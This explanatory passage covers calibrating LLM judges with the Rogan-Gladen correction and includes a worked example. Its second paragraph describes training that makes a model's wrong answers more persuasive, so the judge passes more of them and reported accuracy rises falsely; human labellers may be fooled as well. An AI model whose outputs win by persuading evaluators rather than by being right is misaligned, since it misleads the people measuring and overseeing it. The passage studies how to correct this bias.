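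Optimisation can also invalidate a calibration. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct the results of an imperfect medical screening test, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites their work. For a judge that passes or fails answers, the correction is

share of right answers = (overall pass rate − w) / (c − w)

where c is the share of right answers that the judge passes and w is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Suppose calibration shows that c is 90 per cent and w is 20 per cent. If the judge passes 69 per cent of a model's answers, the formula correctly estimates that 70 per cent are right.

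Now suppose that training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so the judge passes half of them, while the share of right answers stays at 70 per cent. The overall pass rate rises to 78 per cent. With the old calibration, the formula gives an estimate of 83 per cent right answers, a false gain of 13 points. Collecting more answers would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the bias.

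The remedy is to recalibrate the judge on the new model's answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that does this using a random sample of answers that the user labels by hand. Recalibration can remove the false gain in the example if the labellers recognise the wrong answers. If training has also made those answers more convincing to people, the labellers' mistakes will carry over into the new calibration.
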